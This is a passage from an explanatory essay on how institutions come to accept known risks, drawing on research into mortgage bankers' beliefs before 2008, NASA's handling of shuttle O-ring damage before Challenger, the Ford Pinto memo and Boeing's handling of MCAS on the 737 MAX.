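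Whether people avoided buying is a fairer test, because anyone who suspected a bubble could choose not to buy. The researchers counted purchases of second homes and moves to more expensive homes, but left out first homes, which people tend to buy at a certain stage of life. In 2005 the securitization staff made 0.121 such purchases per homeowner, against 0.070 for the analysts and 0.082 for the lawyers. Adjusted for age and for already owning several homes, the gap with the analysts was 0.068, significant at the 1 percent level, and the gap with the lawyers was 0.037, which was not statistically significant.

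The evidence that securitization staff were unusually keen on housing is weaker than the 2005 figures suggest. The adjusted gap between staff and analysts was not significant in 2004 or 2006 alone. The staff had also bought more than the analysts in 2002, before what the researchers counted as the bubble years, so some of them may simply have liked property. When the researchers compared staff and analysts at the same 19 firms, the gap for 2004–2005 shrank to 0.025 and was no longer significant. But the bad-incentives account implies that the staff bought less than others, and the researchers found no sign of that.

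Securitization staff were boldest in Southern California, where the bubble was largest. House prices in Los Angeles rose by more than 170 percent between 2000 and their peak in 2006, then fell by more than 40 percent. Among homeowners in Southern California, the adjusted gap between securitization staff and analysts in 2004–2005 was 0.218, compared with 0.055 around New York, although the Californian comparison involved only 52 people.

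The researchers compared each person's return with what it would have been if they had kept the homes they owned at the start of 2000. By the end of 2010, buying and selling homes had lowered the securitization staff's return by 3.8 percentage points, and the analysts' and lawyers' returns by about 2 points each. After adjustment, the securitization staff did 2.7 points worse than the analysts, a statistically significant difference. They also did worse than the lawyers, but that difference was not statistically significant.

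The spending test has the weakest data, because incomes on mortgage applications probably leave out some kinds of pay. The average income of securitization staff who bought homes rose from $246,000 in 2000–2003 to $339,000 in 2004–2006. If they had expected their bonuses to disappear, they would have bought homes that were cheap relative to this income. But the average price the staff paid rose from 3.2 to 3.4 times their income, and the analysts' ratio rose similarly.

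There is little sign that securitization staff foresaw a crash and bought houses anyway, leaving the risk to their mortgage lenders. The median buyer among them borrowed about 80 percent of the price throughout, and the group didn't favour states where a lender can't pursue a defaulting borrower's other assets.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledged what they couldn't test. They had data on the staff's homes but not on all their finances, so some of the staff may have bet against housing in other ways, although such bets are costly and don't closely track the price of a particular house. The staff weren't subprime borrowers, so their purchases aren't direct evidence of what they thought of subprime loans. The researchers also couldn't tell whether people were unaware through honest error or motivated reasoning. Even if the average person was unaware, a minority may have known.

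One comparison in the 2012 draft bears on that gap. Cheng and colleagues found that lawyers who practised real estate law did significantly better with their own homes from 2004 to 2010 than the securitization staff or other lawyers, mostly by buying less. The real estate lawyers knew the market but weren't parties to the deals. If the result is sound, people without a stake in the boom could see something that the bankers couldn't, which favours motivated reasoning over bad luck. But the draft was preliminary, and Cheng and colleagues left this comparison out of the published article, where they allowed that even someone who processed all the available information rationally might not have spotted the bubble.

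### Forecasts of a fall that few expected

House purchases show only that bankers didn't act as if a crash was coming. What their firms wrote at the time gives some idea of where their reasoning went wrong. Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues (2009), in *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis*, split the growth in foreclosures into two parts:

df/dt = df/dp × dp/dt

Here f stands for foreclosures, p for house prices and t for time. The term df/dp is how strongly foreclosures respond to a change in prices, and dp/dt is how fast prices change. An analyst could have missed the crisis by getting either one wrong.

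The researchers first checked whether anyone could have predicted how foreclosures would respond to house prices. They fitted standard default models to data available at the end of 2004, then fed in the actual house prices from later years. The models predicted a large rise in foreclosures, though smaller than the real one. Property records from Massachusetts, where prices had fallen in the early 1990s, would have given a better estimate, but the industry doesn't seem to have used them.

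Foote and colleagues then read the banks' own research, including scenarios that analysts at Lehman Brothers published in August 2005, three years before the investment bank failed. They reproduce the analysts' projected losses for a typical pool of new subprime loans under each of five scenarios.

| Scenario | Annual change in house prices | Probability | Loss on the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | +11% | 15% | 1 to 6% across these three |
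| Modestly aggressive | +8% | 15% | |
| Base | slowing to +5% | 50% | |
| Pessimistic | 0% for three years, then +5% | 15% | 11.1% |
| Meltdown | −5% for three years, then +5% | 5% | 17.1% |

Prices over the next three years did slightly worse than in the meltdown scenario, and by 2012 forecasters put the losses on similar pools at about 22 percent. The analysts had understood quite well what a fall in prices would do, but the probabilities they assigned gave an expected loss of only 3 to 7 percent. They didn't discuss the consequences of a meltdown, although their tables showed that it would damage even highly rated securities.

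Analysts at other banks made similar forecasts, but those at Standard & Poor's, a credit rating agency, greatly underestimated the losses that a fall in house prices would cause. Gerardi and colleagues concluded that the main mistake was most analysts' belief that house prices could not fall 20 percent nationwide.

One outcome can't prove a 5 percent estimate wrong, since events with a 5 percent chance do happen. The analysts also had a reason for their estimate. Researchers at another bank noted in December 2005 that national house prices hadn't fallen in any year since at least 1972. Risky loans had also done well, and each success made the next relaxation of standards look safer. Even among those who borrowed in 2005 with little or no proof of income, only about 10 percent were in serious trouble two years later.

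But Foote and colleagues consider even Lehman's base scenario optimistic. Robert Shiller had published figures showing that house prices had risen by less than 1 percent a year after inflation between 1890 and 2004. John Paulson, a hedge fund manager with no background in mortgages and no inside information about the loans, saw that prices would have to fall by almost 40 percent to return to their long-run trend. He made $15 billion by betting against subprime loans.

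Optimism also persisted as prices fell. In its regular updates, one bank reported "early stabilization signs" in December 2006, "continued stabilization" in March 2007 and "near the bottom" in September 2007. The November title began with "UGLY!" This looks like motivated reasoning. Gerardi and colleagues noted that an analyst could have stayed hopeful just by choosing the version of a default model that predicted the fewest defaults.

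The economist Deborah Lucas accepted much of this in a comment published alongside Gerardi and colleagues' paper, but not the conclusion about beliefs. She thought analysts' reports were weak evidence of what investors expected. She concluded from a range of financial indicators that many investors must have recognised that large losses were possible, and had no incentive to avoid the risk. This is close to the indifference explanation. Her doubt about the reports is reasonable, because the banks that published them also sold mortgage securities and had little to gain from gloomy forecasts. Bankers' own house purchases don't have this problem, so the housing data and the reports together are stronger evidence than either would be alone.

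Who lost money is another clue to what mortgage bankers believed. Foote and colleagues found that six of the ten institutions with the largest subprime losses by June 2008 had both packaged subprime loans and owned companies that made them. A bank's loss doesn't show what its employees believed, since they may have kept their bonuses. But executives at Bear Stearns, an investment bank deeply involved in subprime lending, had put their own money into two of the bank's hedge funds, which lost enormous sums on mortgage securities in 2007. It's hard to see why they would have done that if they expected a crash.

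### What firms knew about the loans

The evidence about the loans themselves is very different. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that in September 2004 executives at Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, recognised that many of their loans could have "catastrophic consequences", and that the company kept making them. Investment banks hired Clayton Holdings to check samples of loans before buying them. Between January 2006 and June 2007, Clayton judged that 28 percent of the loans it checked fell short of the required standards, and the banks accepted 39 percent of those anyway. The commission read many of the prospectuses for investors and found that they left out this information.

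Foote and colleagues argue that investors were well informed. Sellers labelled each loan with a code that showed whether anyone had verified the borrower's income and assets, so investors knew when they were buying loans without proof of income. Most foreclosures also did not result from payments rising when a low introductory rate ended. Of the borrowers who lost their homes between 2007 and 2010, 84 percent had the same monthly payment when they first fell behind as when they took out the loan.

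However, some of what sellers told investors was false. In *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries*, Tomasz Piskorski, Amit Seru and James Witkin compared sellers' descriptions of loans with other records of the same borrowers. In roughly one loan in ten, the seller had failed to report a second loan on the house or had said the owner lived there when the owner was renting it out. These loans defaulted far more often than similar ones. The false statements seem to have entered between the lender and the investor, so it is harder to blame them all on dishonest borrowers.

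In *Who Facilitated Misreporting in Securitized Loans?* (2016), John Griffin and Gonzalo Maturana also counted inflated valuations, and found at least one sign of misreporting in nearly half of the loans they studied. That figure depends more on judgment, because a valuation well above a statistical estimate may be an honest disagreement, whereas the existence of a second loan on a house is a matter of fact.

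*Ten Years of Evidence*, Griffin's 2021 review of the research, concluded that the banks that assembled the securities had knowingly misreported the loans in them. Emails that came out in later lawsuits support that conclusion, since in some of them staff called their own securities garbage. Cheng and colleagues note that those emails rarely came from top executives. They came from people who put the securities together, much like the people whose house purchases show no sign that they feared a crash.

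### Pay at the top

The housing study does not cover chief executives, and researchers' debate about them has focused mainly on their pay. Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann (2010) found that the top five executives at Bear Stearns and at Lehman Brothers took out large sums in performance pay between 2000 and 2008, the year both firms collapsed. An executive who has already collected years of bonuses has less to fear from a collapse, so such pay lowers s, the share of a loss that the decision-maker bears.

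Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz (2011) found no evidence that banks did better in the crisis when their chief executives' interests were more closely aligned with those of shareholders. They also found that chief executives generally hadn't sold their shares before the crash, so they lost heavily. This suggests the executives underestimated the risk.

Both findings can be true, because an executive can be rich enough to survive a collapse and still not expect one. Fahlenbrach and Stulz's comparison tests only whether managers were failing their shareholders. Shareholders may want a bank to take large risks, because they can lose no more than their investment, while depositors, taxpayers and borrowers bear the rest of the losses. Cheng and colleagues cite research suggesting that banks' risk-taking matched what shareholders wanted. A chief executive whose interests match the shareholders'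 could be as indifferent to everyone else as they are.

### Whether the two bodies of evidence conflict

A banker can know that a loan is misdescribed and still expect no losses if he believes rising house prices will cover them. Suppose the banker in the earlier example knows that the borrower invented his income, which raises the chance of default to 30 percent. A default still costs $40,000 if prices fall and nothing if they rise, and the banker earns $2,000 for making the loan. The table shows how the outcome depends on who bears the loss and how likely the banker thinks prices are to fall.

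| | Thinks a fall is 5 percent likely | Thinks a fall is 50 percent likely |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the loan | Expects to lose $600, so lends | Expects to lose $6,000, so refuses |
| Sells the loan | Expects to lose nothing, so lends | Expects to lose nothing, so lends |

In a short summary of their research, Cheng, Raina and Xiong wrote that their findings don't contradict the evidence that bad incentives led to lax subprime lending. On their reading, if Wall Street was complicit, it didn't expect a wider crash to result.

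One result in the housing study fits this combination well. Of the 400 securitization staff, 161 worked for firms that issued mortgage securities and 239 for firms that invested in them. The issuers' staff were better placed to know about defects in the loans. If they had concluded from those defects that the market would crash, they should have done better with their own homes. Instead, their dealings cost them 7.2 percentage points, against 1.6 for the investors' staff. The people who gained most from the boom seem to have been among those who believed in it most strongly. Motivated reasoning could explain this, but so could selection. Cheng and colleagues suggest that firms may prefer to hire optimists, who need less pay to take risks.

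The two literatures disagree about what caused the crash. Gerardi and colleagues found that the average loan made in 2006 defaulted more often than the riskiest category of loans made in 2004, so the change in the mix of loans was too small to explain the rise in defaults. They attributed most of the rise to falling house prices. But they measured risk partly from sellers' descriptions of the loans, and they acknowledged that lending standards might have worsened in ways their data didn't capture. Griffin argues that fraudulent lending helped drive up house prices where it was concentrated. If he is right, false loan descriptions helped create the rising prices that made bankers think those descriptions were harmless.

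The misreporting was wrong even if the sellers were sincerely optimistic. A mortgage seller who hides a second loan on a house exposes the buyer of the mortgage to a risk the buyer hasn't agreed to take, even if the seller thinks the risk is small. Believing that house prices will rise also makes the lie easier to tell, because it seems unlikely to hurt anyone.

The table also suggests why the mortgage business would have been hard to fix. The banker refuses to make the loan only if he would bear the loss and also expects house prices to fall. Requiring him to keep the loan wouldn't have been enough while he thought a fall was 5 percent likely, nor would giving him a better forecast while he could still sell the loan. Real banks passed on only part of the risk, since they sold many of their loans but kept large amounts of the securities built from them.

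## How organisations come to accept a known risk

Many mortgage bankers knew that their loans were flawed and expected rising house prices to make the flaws harmless. The people responsible for the space shuttle's booster rockets took a similar view of damage to the rockets' rubber seals. For more than four years they found the damage, measured it and kept flying. On 28 January 1986 one of these seals failed, and the shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

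Vaughan at first believed the amoral calculator explanation, which she later criticised. She recalled in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that the official report made NASA seem to have "amoral, calculating managers who threw caution to the wind". She then spent a year reading the hearing transcripts. About halfway through, according to *Risk in the rules* (Davies, 1996), she realised that the apparent rule violations were consistent with NASA's own rules. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) tries to explain how people who followed the rules could launch a shuttle with a seal they knew was faulty.

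### A seal that should never have burned

Each booster consisted of stacked steel cases. At every joint between cases, called a field joint, two rubber O-rings closed the gap and a layer of putty kept the heat away from them. At ignition, pressure was meant to push the primary ring into the gap, with the secondary ring as a backup. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings.

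As early as 1977, engineers filled a case with water under high pressure and found that the joint opened slightly, although Thiokol had calculated that it would close. Thiokol didn't think this would cause serious problems, but Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable".

By December 1982, Marshall's managers had accepted that the secondary ring might not work once the joint had opened. They reclassified the joint as a part that had no reliable backup and could destroy the shuttle if it failed. NASA required a backup for such parts, so officials waived this requirement in March 1983, less than a week before the next flight. Yet many managers still thought of the joint as having two seals. Glynn Lunney, who helped approve the waiver, testified that he had expected the backup to work except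 when the parts fitted together unusually badly.

The table shows how the response changed as the damage got worse.

| Launch | What engineers found afterwards | How NASA and Thiokol responded |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a primary ring | Didn't discuss it at the reviews before the next flight |
| February 1984 | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | Calculated that erosion couldn't exceed 0.090 inches, showed that a ring missing 0.095 inches still sealed, and accepted some erosion |
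| January 1985, at 53°F | Soot had passed primary rings, and a secondary ring showed the effect of heat for the first time | Called the condition undesirable but acceptable |
| April 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed; its secondary ring had lost 0.032 | Blamed the leak test, changed it and kept flying |
| October 1985, at 75°F | Soot had passed primary rings in two field joints | Didn't mention it at the top-level review before the next flight |

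In 1981 any erosion was outside what the designers had expected. By 1984 erosion was acceptable up to a calculated limit, and by 1985 engineers were comparing each new problem with a record that already included soot behind the primary ring.

The damage from April 1985 was almost twice the limit. Engineers had calculated the limit assuming that the primary ring would seal, and this one hadn't. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested that this should have cast doubt on the calculation for the field joints too. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, replied that the leak test on that nozzle had used too little air pressure, so the putty could have hidden a ring that was never able to seal. Later tests used more pressure.

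Raising the test pressure was a sensible way to check the seals, but the extra pressure blew holes in the putty, which made it easier for hot gas to reach the rings. Engineers had found only one damaged field joint in the first nine flights. After the test pressure for those joints rose to 200 pounds per square inch, more than half of the missions had damage or leakage there. Both organisations knew about the connection but kept the higher pressure because they wanted to be sure that each ring could seal.

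Mulloy told the commission that the safety margin was wide because a ring could lose 0.125 inches and still seal, about two and a half times the worst erosion in a field joint. But the flight reviews had relied on a predicted maximum of 0.090 inches and a tested limit of 0.095, a margin of about 5 percent. The physicist Richard Feynman, another member of the commission, rejected this way of measuring safety. He argued that a new bridge has no safety factor if a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, because the beam shouldn't have cracked at all.

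### Vaughan's explanation

Vaughan called the gradual acceptance of damage "the normalization of deviance". Engineers and managers who worked on the joint every day explained each new problem, tested the explanation and fixed what they could. When the shuttle came back safely, they had more reason to trust the explanation. Vaughan told Davies that much of what looked reckless to outsiders was ordinary practice in aerospace engineering, because no ground test could reproduce all the forces of a flight and engineers learned from actual flights.

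Vaughan attributes how long this went on to a culture of production and to structural secrecy, in a passage quoted in Goodreads' *The Challenger Launch Decision Quotes*. The working group's confidence in itself wasn't enough to explain it.

She used the term "culture of production" to mean that people throughout the organisation treated compromises between cost, schedule and safety as a normal part of the job. An engineer who agreed that flights could continue while others redesigned a part didn't feel he was breaking a rule for money. Political and budget pressure could therefore affect technical judgments without anyone giving an improper order.

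Structural secrecy occurs when dividing work between units keeps people from knowing things, even though nobody is hiding them. NASA's flight reviews went from the contractor to Marshall, then to the shuttle programme office in Houston, then to headquarters. After the cold launch of January 1985, Marshall's managers received an 18-page briefing that said low temperature had made leakage more likely. The top-level review received only one page on the matter, which called the risk acceptable and didn't mention temperature. The booster project also didn't classify erosion as an anomaly, so the system that tracked anomalies between flights never sent it to Houston.

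Outsiders could easily misread NASA's procedures. Mulloy testified that a "launch constraint" only meant that the next review had to check whether the old reasons for flying still held. He had placed one on the shuttle after the damage of April 1985 and then waived it for six flights in a row before *Challenger*, which sounds as if he ignored a ban on launching.

But that example doesn't fully support Vaughan. The commission found no mention of the constraint or its waivers in the briefing documents for the flight reviews. NASA also required managers to report constraints to the programme office in Houston, which apparently didn't know about this one. In this case at least, people seem to have broken the rules, either through carelessness or because they wanted to keep the problem within Marshall.

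### The night before the launch

On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature at the launch site might fall to 18°F overnight. They already had evidence from a bench test that cold rubber was slow to spring back. They had squeezed an O-ring between metal plates, then moved the plates apart to imitate the movement of a joint. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it still hadn't regained contact when they stopped the test after ten minutes. In a real joint, the engineers could count on the secondary ring to seal only in the first 0.17 seconds after ignition.

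In a telephone conference that evening, Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled but wouldn't launch against Thiokol's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch. Thiokol's staff then left the line to talk privately.

Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing for a delay until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior vice president, Jerald Mason, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol's managers rejoined the call about half an hour after leaving it and recommended launching.

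Lund later testified that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and Thiokol couldn't. Suppose the chance of a failed seal, judging by the evidence, is somewhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. Two managers who agree about that evidence will still make opposite decisions if one requires proof of safety to launch and the other requires proof of danger to stop.

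The engineers had better evidence than they realised. They knew of seven flights with heat damage or leakage in the field joints, at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75 degrees, and these temperatures alone show no obvious pattern. Including the flights without damage reveals one, since all four launches at 63 degrees or below had damage, but only three of the 20 at 66 degrees or above did. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest launches would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because investigators chose the comparison after the accident. According to the commission, neither Thiokol nor NASA had made that comparison beforehand.

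### Mistake or choice

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their advice not to launch "to accommodate a major customer". NASA had awarded Thiokol the booster contract, which it then estimated at $800 million. Feynman compared the years of flying with O-ring erosion to Russian roulette, in which each survival makes the next shot seem safer.

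Vaughan replied, in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, that nobody was playing Russian roulette. A technical analysis and a run of safe flights had together convinced engineers and managers that the joint was safe enough.

The philosopher Robert Allinson thought that calling the launch a mistake excused the people who chose it. In *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto* (1998), he argued against Vaughan with evidence from her own book, which says that top NASA officials deliberately weakened the internal safety system and cut spending on tests. He also pointed out that Thiokol's proposal had ranked last of four on engineering design, and that nobody told the crew about the engineers' warnings. In his view, the argument that night was too serious to count as routine.

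NASA's contract with Thiokol is weaker evidence than Allinson suggests. NASA chose Thiokol mainly because it was cheap, but the officials who made the choice specifically praised the joint with two O-rings, which they believed increased reliability. They put cost first without realising that this joint would be the problem.

His point about the crew is stronger. The astronauts bore the largest share of the loss and had the least information. If they had heard the argument, they might have asked for proof of safety, which Thiokol normally had to provide.

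The evidence from the engineers partly supports Vaughan. Boisjoly warned in July 1985 that a failure in a field joint could kill the crew, but he asked for a team to fix the joint, not for NASA to stop flying. He testified that he had been comfortable with continuing to fly under normal conditions. Even the proposed limit of 53°F was the temperature of the launch that had produced some of the worst damage. Like their managers, the engineers judged a launch by whether it fell within past experience, and *Challenger* fell outside it. Robert Ebeling, another Thiokol engineer, went further and thought the company should ship no more motors until it had fixed the seals, but by his own account he had not said so "to the right people."

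Incentives still play a part in this process. Vaughan herself said that outside pressures "trickle down" through an organisation in subtle ways. Officials who cut a safety budget may know that they are trading some safety for money. Engineers a few levels down then have fewer tests and less time, and they estimate the danger to be lower than they otherwise would. In the earlier model, a low s at the top can produce a low p̂ that people further down sincerely believe.

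According to Allinson, NASA management put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000, which would allow a launch every day for more than 270 years before a loss became likely. Officials had converted verbal labels into numbers, so "remote" became 1 in 100,000. Feynman used past performance to estimate a risk of about 1 in 100. Over the program's 135 flights, two shuttles were lost. A manager who believed management's figure could have cared deeply about the crew and still approved the launch. But that figure had almost no data behind it and was convenient for an agency that had to keep to a schedule, so it looks more like motivated reasoning than honest error.

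NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003 after foam from the fuel tank struck its wing. The investigation board, which Vaughan advised, described a process much like the one before *Challenger*. Many of the people at the agency had been replaced in the seventeen years between the accidents, so the cause probably wasn't a few bad managers. But the agency still had budgets and launch schedules to meet, so we can't tell from the repetition whether culture or incentives mattered more.

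### The memo about the Ford Pinto

The Ford Pinto looks like the opposite case, in which people calculated the deaths and went ahead. Ford began selling this small car in 1970 with the fuel tank behind the rear axle, where a rear-end crash could rupture it. In the memo that Vaughan cited in 1998 as support for the amoral calculator explanation, Ford valued the benefits of safer fuel systems at about $49.5 million: 180 deaths avoided at $200,000 each, 180 serious burns at $67,000 each and 2,100 burned vehicles at $700 each. Ford put the cost of modifying 12.5 million vehicles, at $11 each, at about $137 million. The memo became famous as proof that Ford had knowingly accepted deaths and burns among its customers to save money.

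The legal scholar Gary Schwartz had already shown, in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), that Ford wrote the memo for the federal safety regulator, to argue against a proposed rule on fuel leaks in cars that roll over. Its figures covered the whole American industry, and the $200,000 it assigned to a life came from the regulator. Ford wrote the memo in 1973, so it can't have guided the design of a car that had been on sale since 1970.

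The government counted 27 deaths from fires after rear-end collisions in Pintos, far fewer than the hundreds or thousands in popular accounts. A WardsAuto columnist later admitted repeating the exaggeration. But Schwartz still thought it plausible, based on evidence in a California lawsuit, that Ford had rejected improvements to the tank because of their cost, knowing that this would put some lives at risk.

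The sociologists Matthew Lee and M. David Ermann went further in *Pinto "Madness" as a Flawed Landmark Narrative* (1999), arguing that nobody at Ford had decided to sell a car they considered unsafe. Engineers in separate units followed the normal practice for small cars, at a time when no federal standard covered rear-end crashes. The staff who wrote the memo were dealing with a regulator and weren't designing the Pinto.

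Ford's own crash tests are the hardest evidence to reconcile with Lee and Ermann's account. According to the law professor Richard Epstein, publicity about Indiana's prosecution of Ford over a fatal Pinto fire included claims that the tests had shown the car's rear end to be weak. The jury acquitted Ford. If the claims were right, some people at Ford knew that the tank could leak, and Lee and Ermann's account holds only if those people saw this as ordinary for a small car. NASA's treatment of the O-rings shows that this is possible, but someone who had knowingly accepted the risk to save a few dollars per car would give the same explanation afterwards.

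### Who knew and who decided

In Vaughan's account, an organisation can accept a serious risk without any one person both recognising the danger and deciding to accept it. Boisjoly and Thompson feared that the cold would defeat the seals, but they had no power to stop the launch. Jesse Moore at headquarters and Arnold Aldrich in Houston could have stopped it, but both testified that they hadn't heard about Thiokol's objections. Such cases are difficult for courts, which usually look for knowledge in one person's mind. Vaughan also doubted that the threat of punishment would deter people who didn't think they were doing anything wrong.

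Mulloy comes closest to being an exception. He knew the history of the damage, had waived the constraint himself and had heard the engineers' case. He telephoned Aldrich that night about the ships that would recover the boosters, but didn't mention the seals. He later said that the question belonged at his level and that Thiokol had resolved it. Mulloy had all the important facts, so if he made an honest error, it was in judging what they meant. His silence is also what one would expect from a manager who wanted to launch and knew that Aldrich might object.

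The commission thought it highly unlikely that the senior officials would have launched if they had known everything. The launch director, Gene Thomas, also said he would have waited for 53 degrees. Both judgments came after the accident, when it would have been hard to say anything else. An earlier case shows what headquarters did with the facts. In August 1985, Thiokol and Marshall managers gave officials there a briefing that listed every known case of damage to the seals. The commission judged it detailed enough to require a fix before the next flight. But the briefing also concluded that it was safe to keep flying, and NASA continued to launch.

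## What Boeing knew about MCAS before the crashes

Boeing had less evidence of a problem before the first 737 MAX crash than NASA had before *Challenger*. NASA's engineers had more than four years of damaged seals to examine. The 737 MAX had carried passengers for only 17 months, and the warnings about MCAS came from simulator sessions, test flights and questions in emails. Many of the records are now public, so we can examine who received each warning and how they interpreted it.

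### How MCAS worked

In 2011 Airbus was selling a new, more efficient version of its A320, and Boeing thought it had no time to design a rival from scratch. It decided to put larger engines on the 737, a 1967 design. The 737 sits so low that the previous model's engines cleared the ground by only 17 inches, so Boeing had to mount the new ones further forward and higher up.

This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Adding thrust at a high angle pitched the nose up even more, towards a stall, in which the wings lose lift. In one test manoeuvre, a tight turn at high speed, pilots felt the control column go slack, although FAA rules required smooth resistance. Engineers tried attaching small metal vanes to the wings, which didn't work well enough, and then turned to software, MCAS. When the angle of attack was too high,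 MCAS would tilt the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

Boeing had already put a version of MCAS on an Air Force refuelling tanker. That version used at least two angle-of-attack sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation and stopped if the pilot pulled back on the controls. On the MAX, MCAS used one sensor per flight, alternating between left and right. If that sensor stuck at a high reading, it would still read high after MCAS lowered the nose, so MCAS would push the nose down again after the pilots trimmed it back up. To stop MCAS for good, they had to work out what was happening and flip two switches that cut power to the stabilizer's motor.

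The first MCAS design for the MAX would have been much harder to trigger by accident, because it required a high G-force as well as a high angle of attack. It could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft also handled badly near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, about four times as much. Slow flight doesn't produce high G-forces, so Boeing removed that requirement, and one false angle reading could now trigger MCAS. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing did not redo its analysis of what would happen if the more powerful system failed.

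MCAS activated more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight that crashed and four times on the Ethiopian one. The Lion Air aircraft had survived the same fault the day before, when a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to use the switches. The captain didn't mention the switches in the maintenance log, so the next crew had to work out the solution themselves, as Boeing had assumed any crew could.

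### The pilot who took ten seconds

Aircraft makers classify each possible failure by how bad its consequences would be. Boeing classified an unwanted activation of MCAS as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", partly because it assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. A system doesn't need a backup if its failure is classified as "major", so MCAS could rely on one sensor.

In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react in a simulator. He found the result catastrophic because the aircraft had picked up more speed than he could control. But emails from that month, reported in Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*, show that an employee who had flown one of the sessions reacted faster. When a colleague asked him whether pilots who knew the system would respond quickly enough, he answered that it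 needed more analysis. Boeing's assumption that pilots would react within four seconds followed accepted FAA standards.

A rough calculation shows how much depended on this assumption. Regulators expect a catastrophic failure to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Suppose that a sensor sticks at a high reading once in 100,000 hours (an invented figure). The plane would then stay within the limit only if no more than one crew in 10,000 failed to recover. If one crew in 100 were as slow as the test pilot, a plane would crash every 10 million hours, which is 100 times the limit. A handful of simulator sessions can't show whether one crew in ten or one in 1,000 is that slow. But if only one in 10,000 were, Boeing would have been extremely unlikely to see a slow reaction in so few sessions.

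Boeing recorded the result in six versions of an internal document on MCAS, written between 2015 and 2018. They stated that pilots typically reacted in about four seconds and that a reaction slower than ten seconds would be catastrophic. The House committee takes this as a sign that Boeing was keenly aware of the finding's importance. But engineers often copy text from one version of a document to the next, so the repetition may mean that nobody was thinking about the finding any more. People who wanted to hide the danger would also have had good reason to delete the statement.

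Boeing never told the FAA about the test, and has said that it didn't have to. At least four of the employees who knew about it were authorised to make safety findings on the FAA's behalf. The test rules out the simplest kind of honest error, in which nobody had any evidence of the danger. Motivated reasoning fits well, since treating the slow pilot as an exception let Boeing keep a cheaper design. But engineers with nothing to gain might have dismissed him too. To tell these explanations apart, it would help to know how many pilots Boeing tested and whether anyone did the further analysis.

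### What a new name would cost

Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to move to the MAX without simulator training. The FAA has five levels of training for pilots switching between versions of an aircraft, from A (reading a bulletin) to E (the most demanding, in a full simulator or an aircraft). Boeing aimed for level B, which pilots can complete on a computer. In 2011 it promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. By early 2017 Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so Boeing stood to lose at least $200 million on that contract, or at least $391 million if Southwest exercised all its options.

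MCAS threatened this goal. In May 2013 Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, listed the training effects of adding it among 14 open risks to the programme. Later that month a group of employees discussed whether to drop the name altogether, because "every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost". They noted in their minutes that if they emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be greater certification and training impact". They decided to keep the name inside Boeing and to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to speed trim, a system the 737 already had. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed to the plan.

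Boeing told the House committee in 2020 that it had repeatedly identified MCAS by name to regulators and customers and had described it as new. The committee accepts that Boeing did not hide the system's existence from the FAA, that MCAS was technically part of speed trim, and that no senior officials attended the 2013 meeting. It complains that Boeing made MCAS sound unimportant.

The minutes are unusually direct evidence of a motive. They show what Boeing stood to gain (B in the earlier model) but not how dangerous its employees thought MCAS was (p̂), because employees who were sure the software was safe would have had just as much reason to avoid extra training. In 2013 the employees were also discussing the weaker version of MCAS.

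But the plan made it harder for anyone else to find the danger. None of the 88 papers the FAA wrote on particular issues with the MAX was about MCAS. A group of employees deliberately chose words that would attract less scrutiny, so this differs from Vaughan's structural secrecy, which arises without anyone trying to hide anything. Their choice is close to strategic ignorance, except that it kept the regulator, not the company, from looking closely.

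In 2019, Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, gave Congress a different reason for leaving MCAS out of the manuals. He said Boeing wanted to give pilots only the information they needed to fly the aircraft. He may have believed this, since people at Boeing had by then spent six years describing MCAS as a minor addition. The 2013 minutes are still better evidence of the original reason, because the employees who wrote them weren't defending themselves after a crash.

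### Questions about the sensor

Boeing's engineers noticed the weaknesses that later caused the crashes. In December 2015 one of them asked in an email whether MCAS could act on a false reading from one failed sensor, or whether the software checked the reading. It was a good question because these sensors are on the outside of the aircraft, where birds and airport equipment can hit them. CNN later counted at least 216 reports to the FAA since 2004 of sensors that had failed or needed repair or adjustment.

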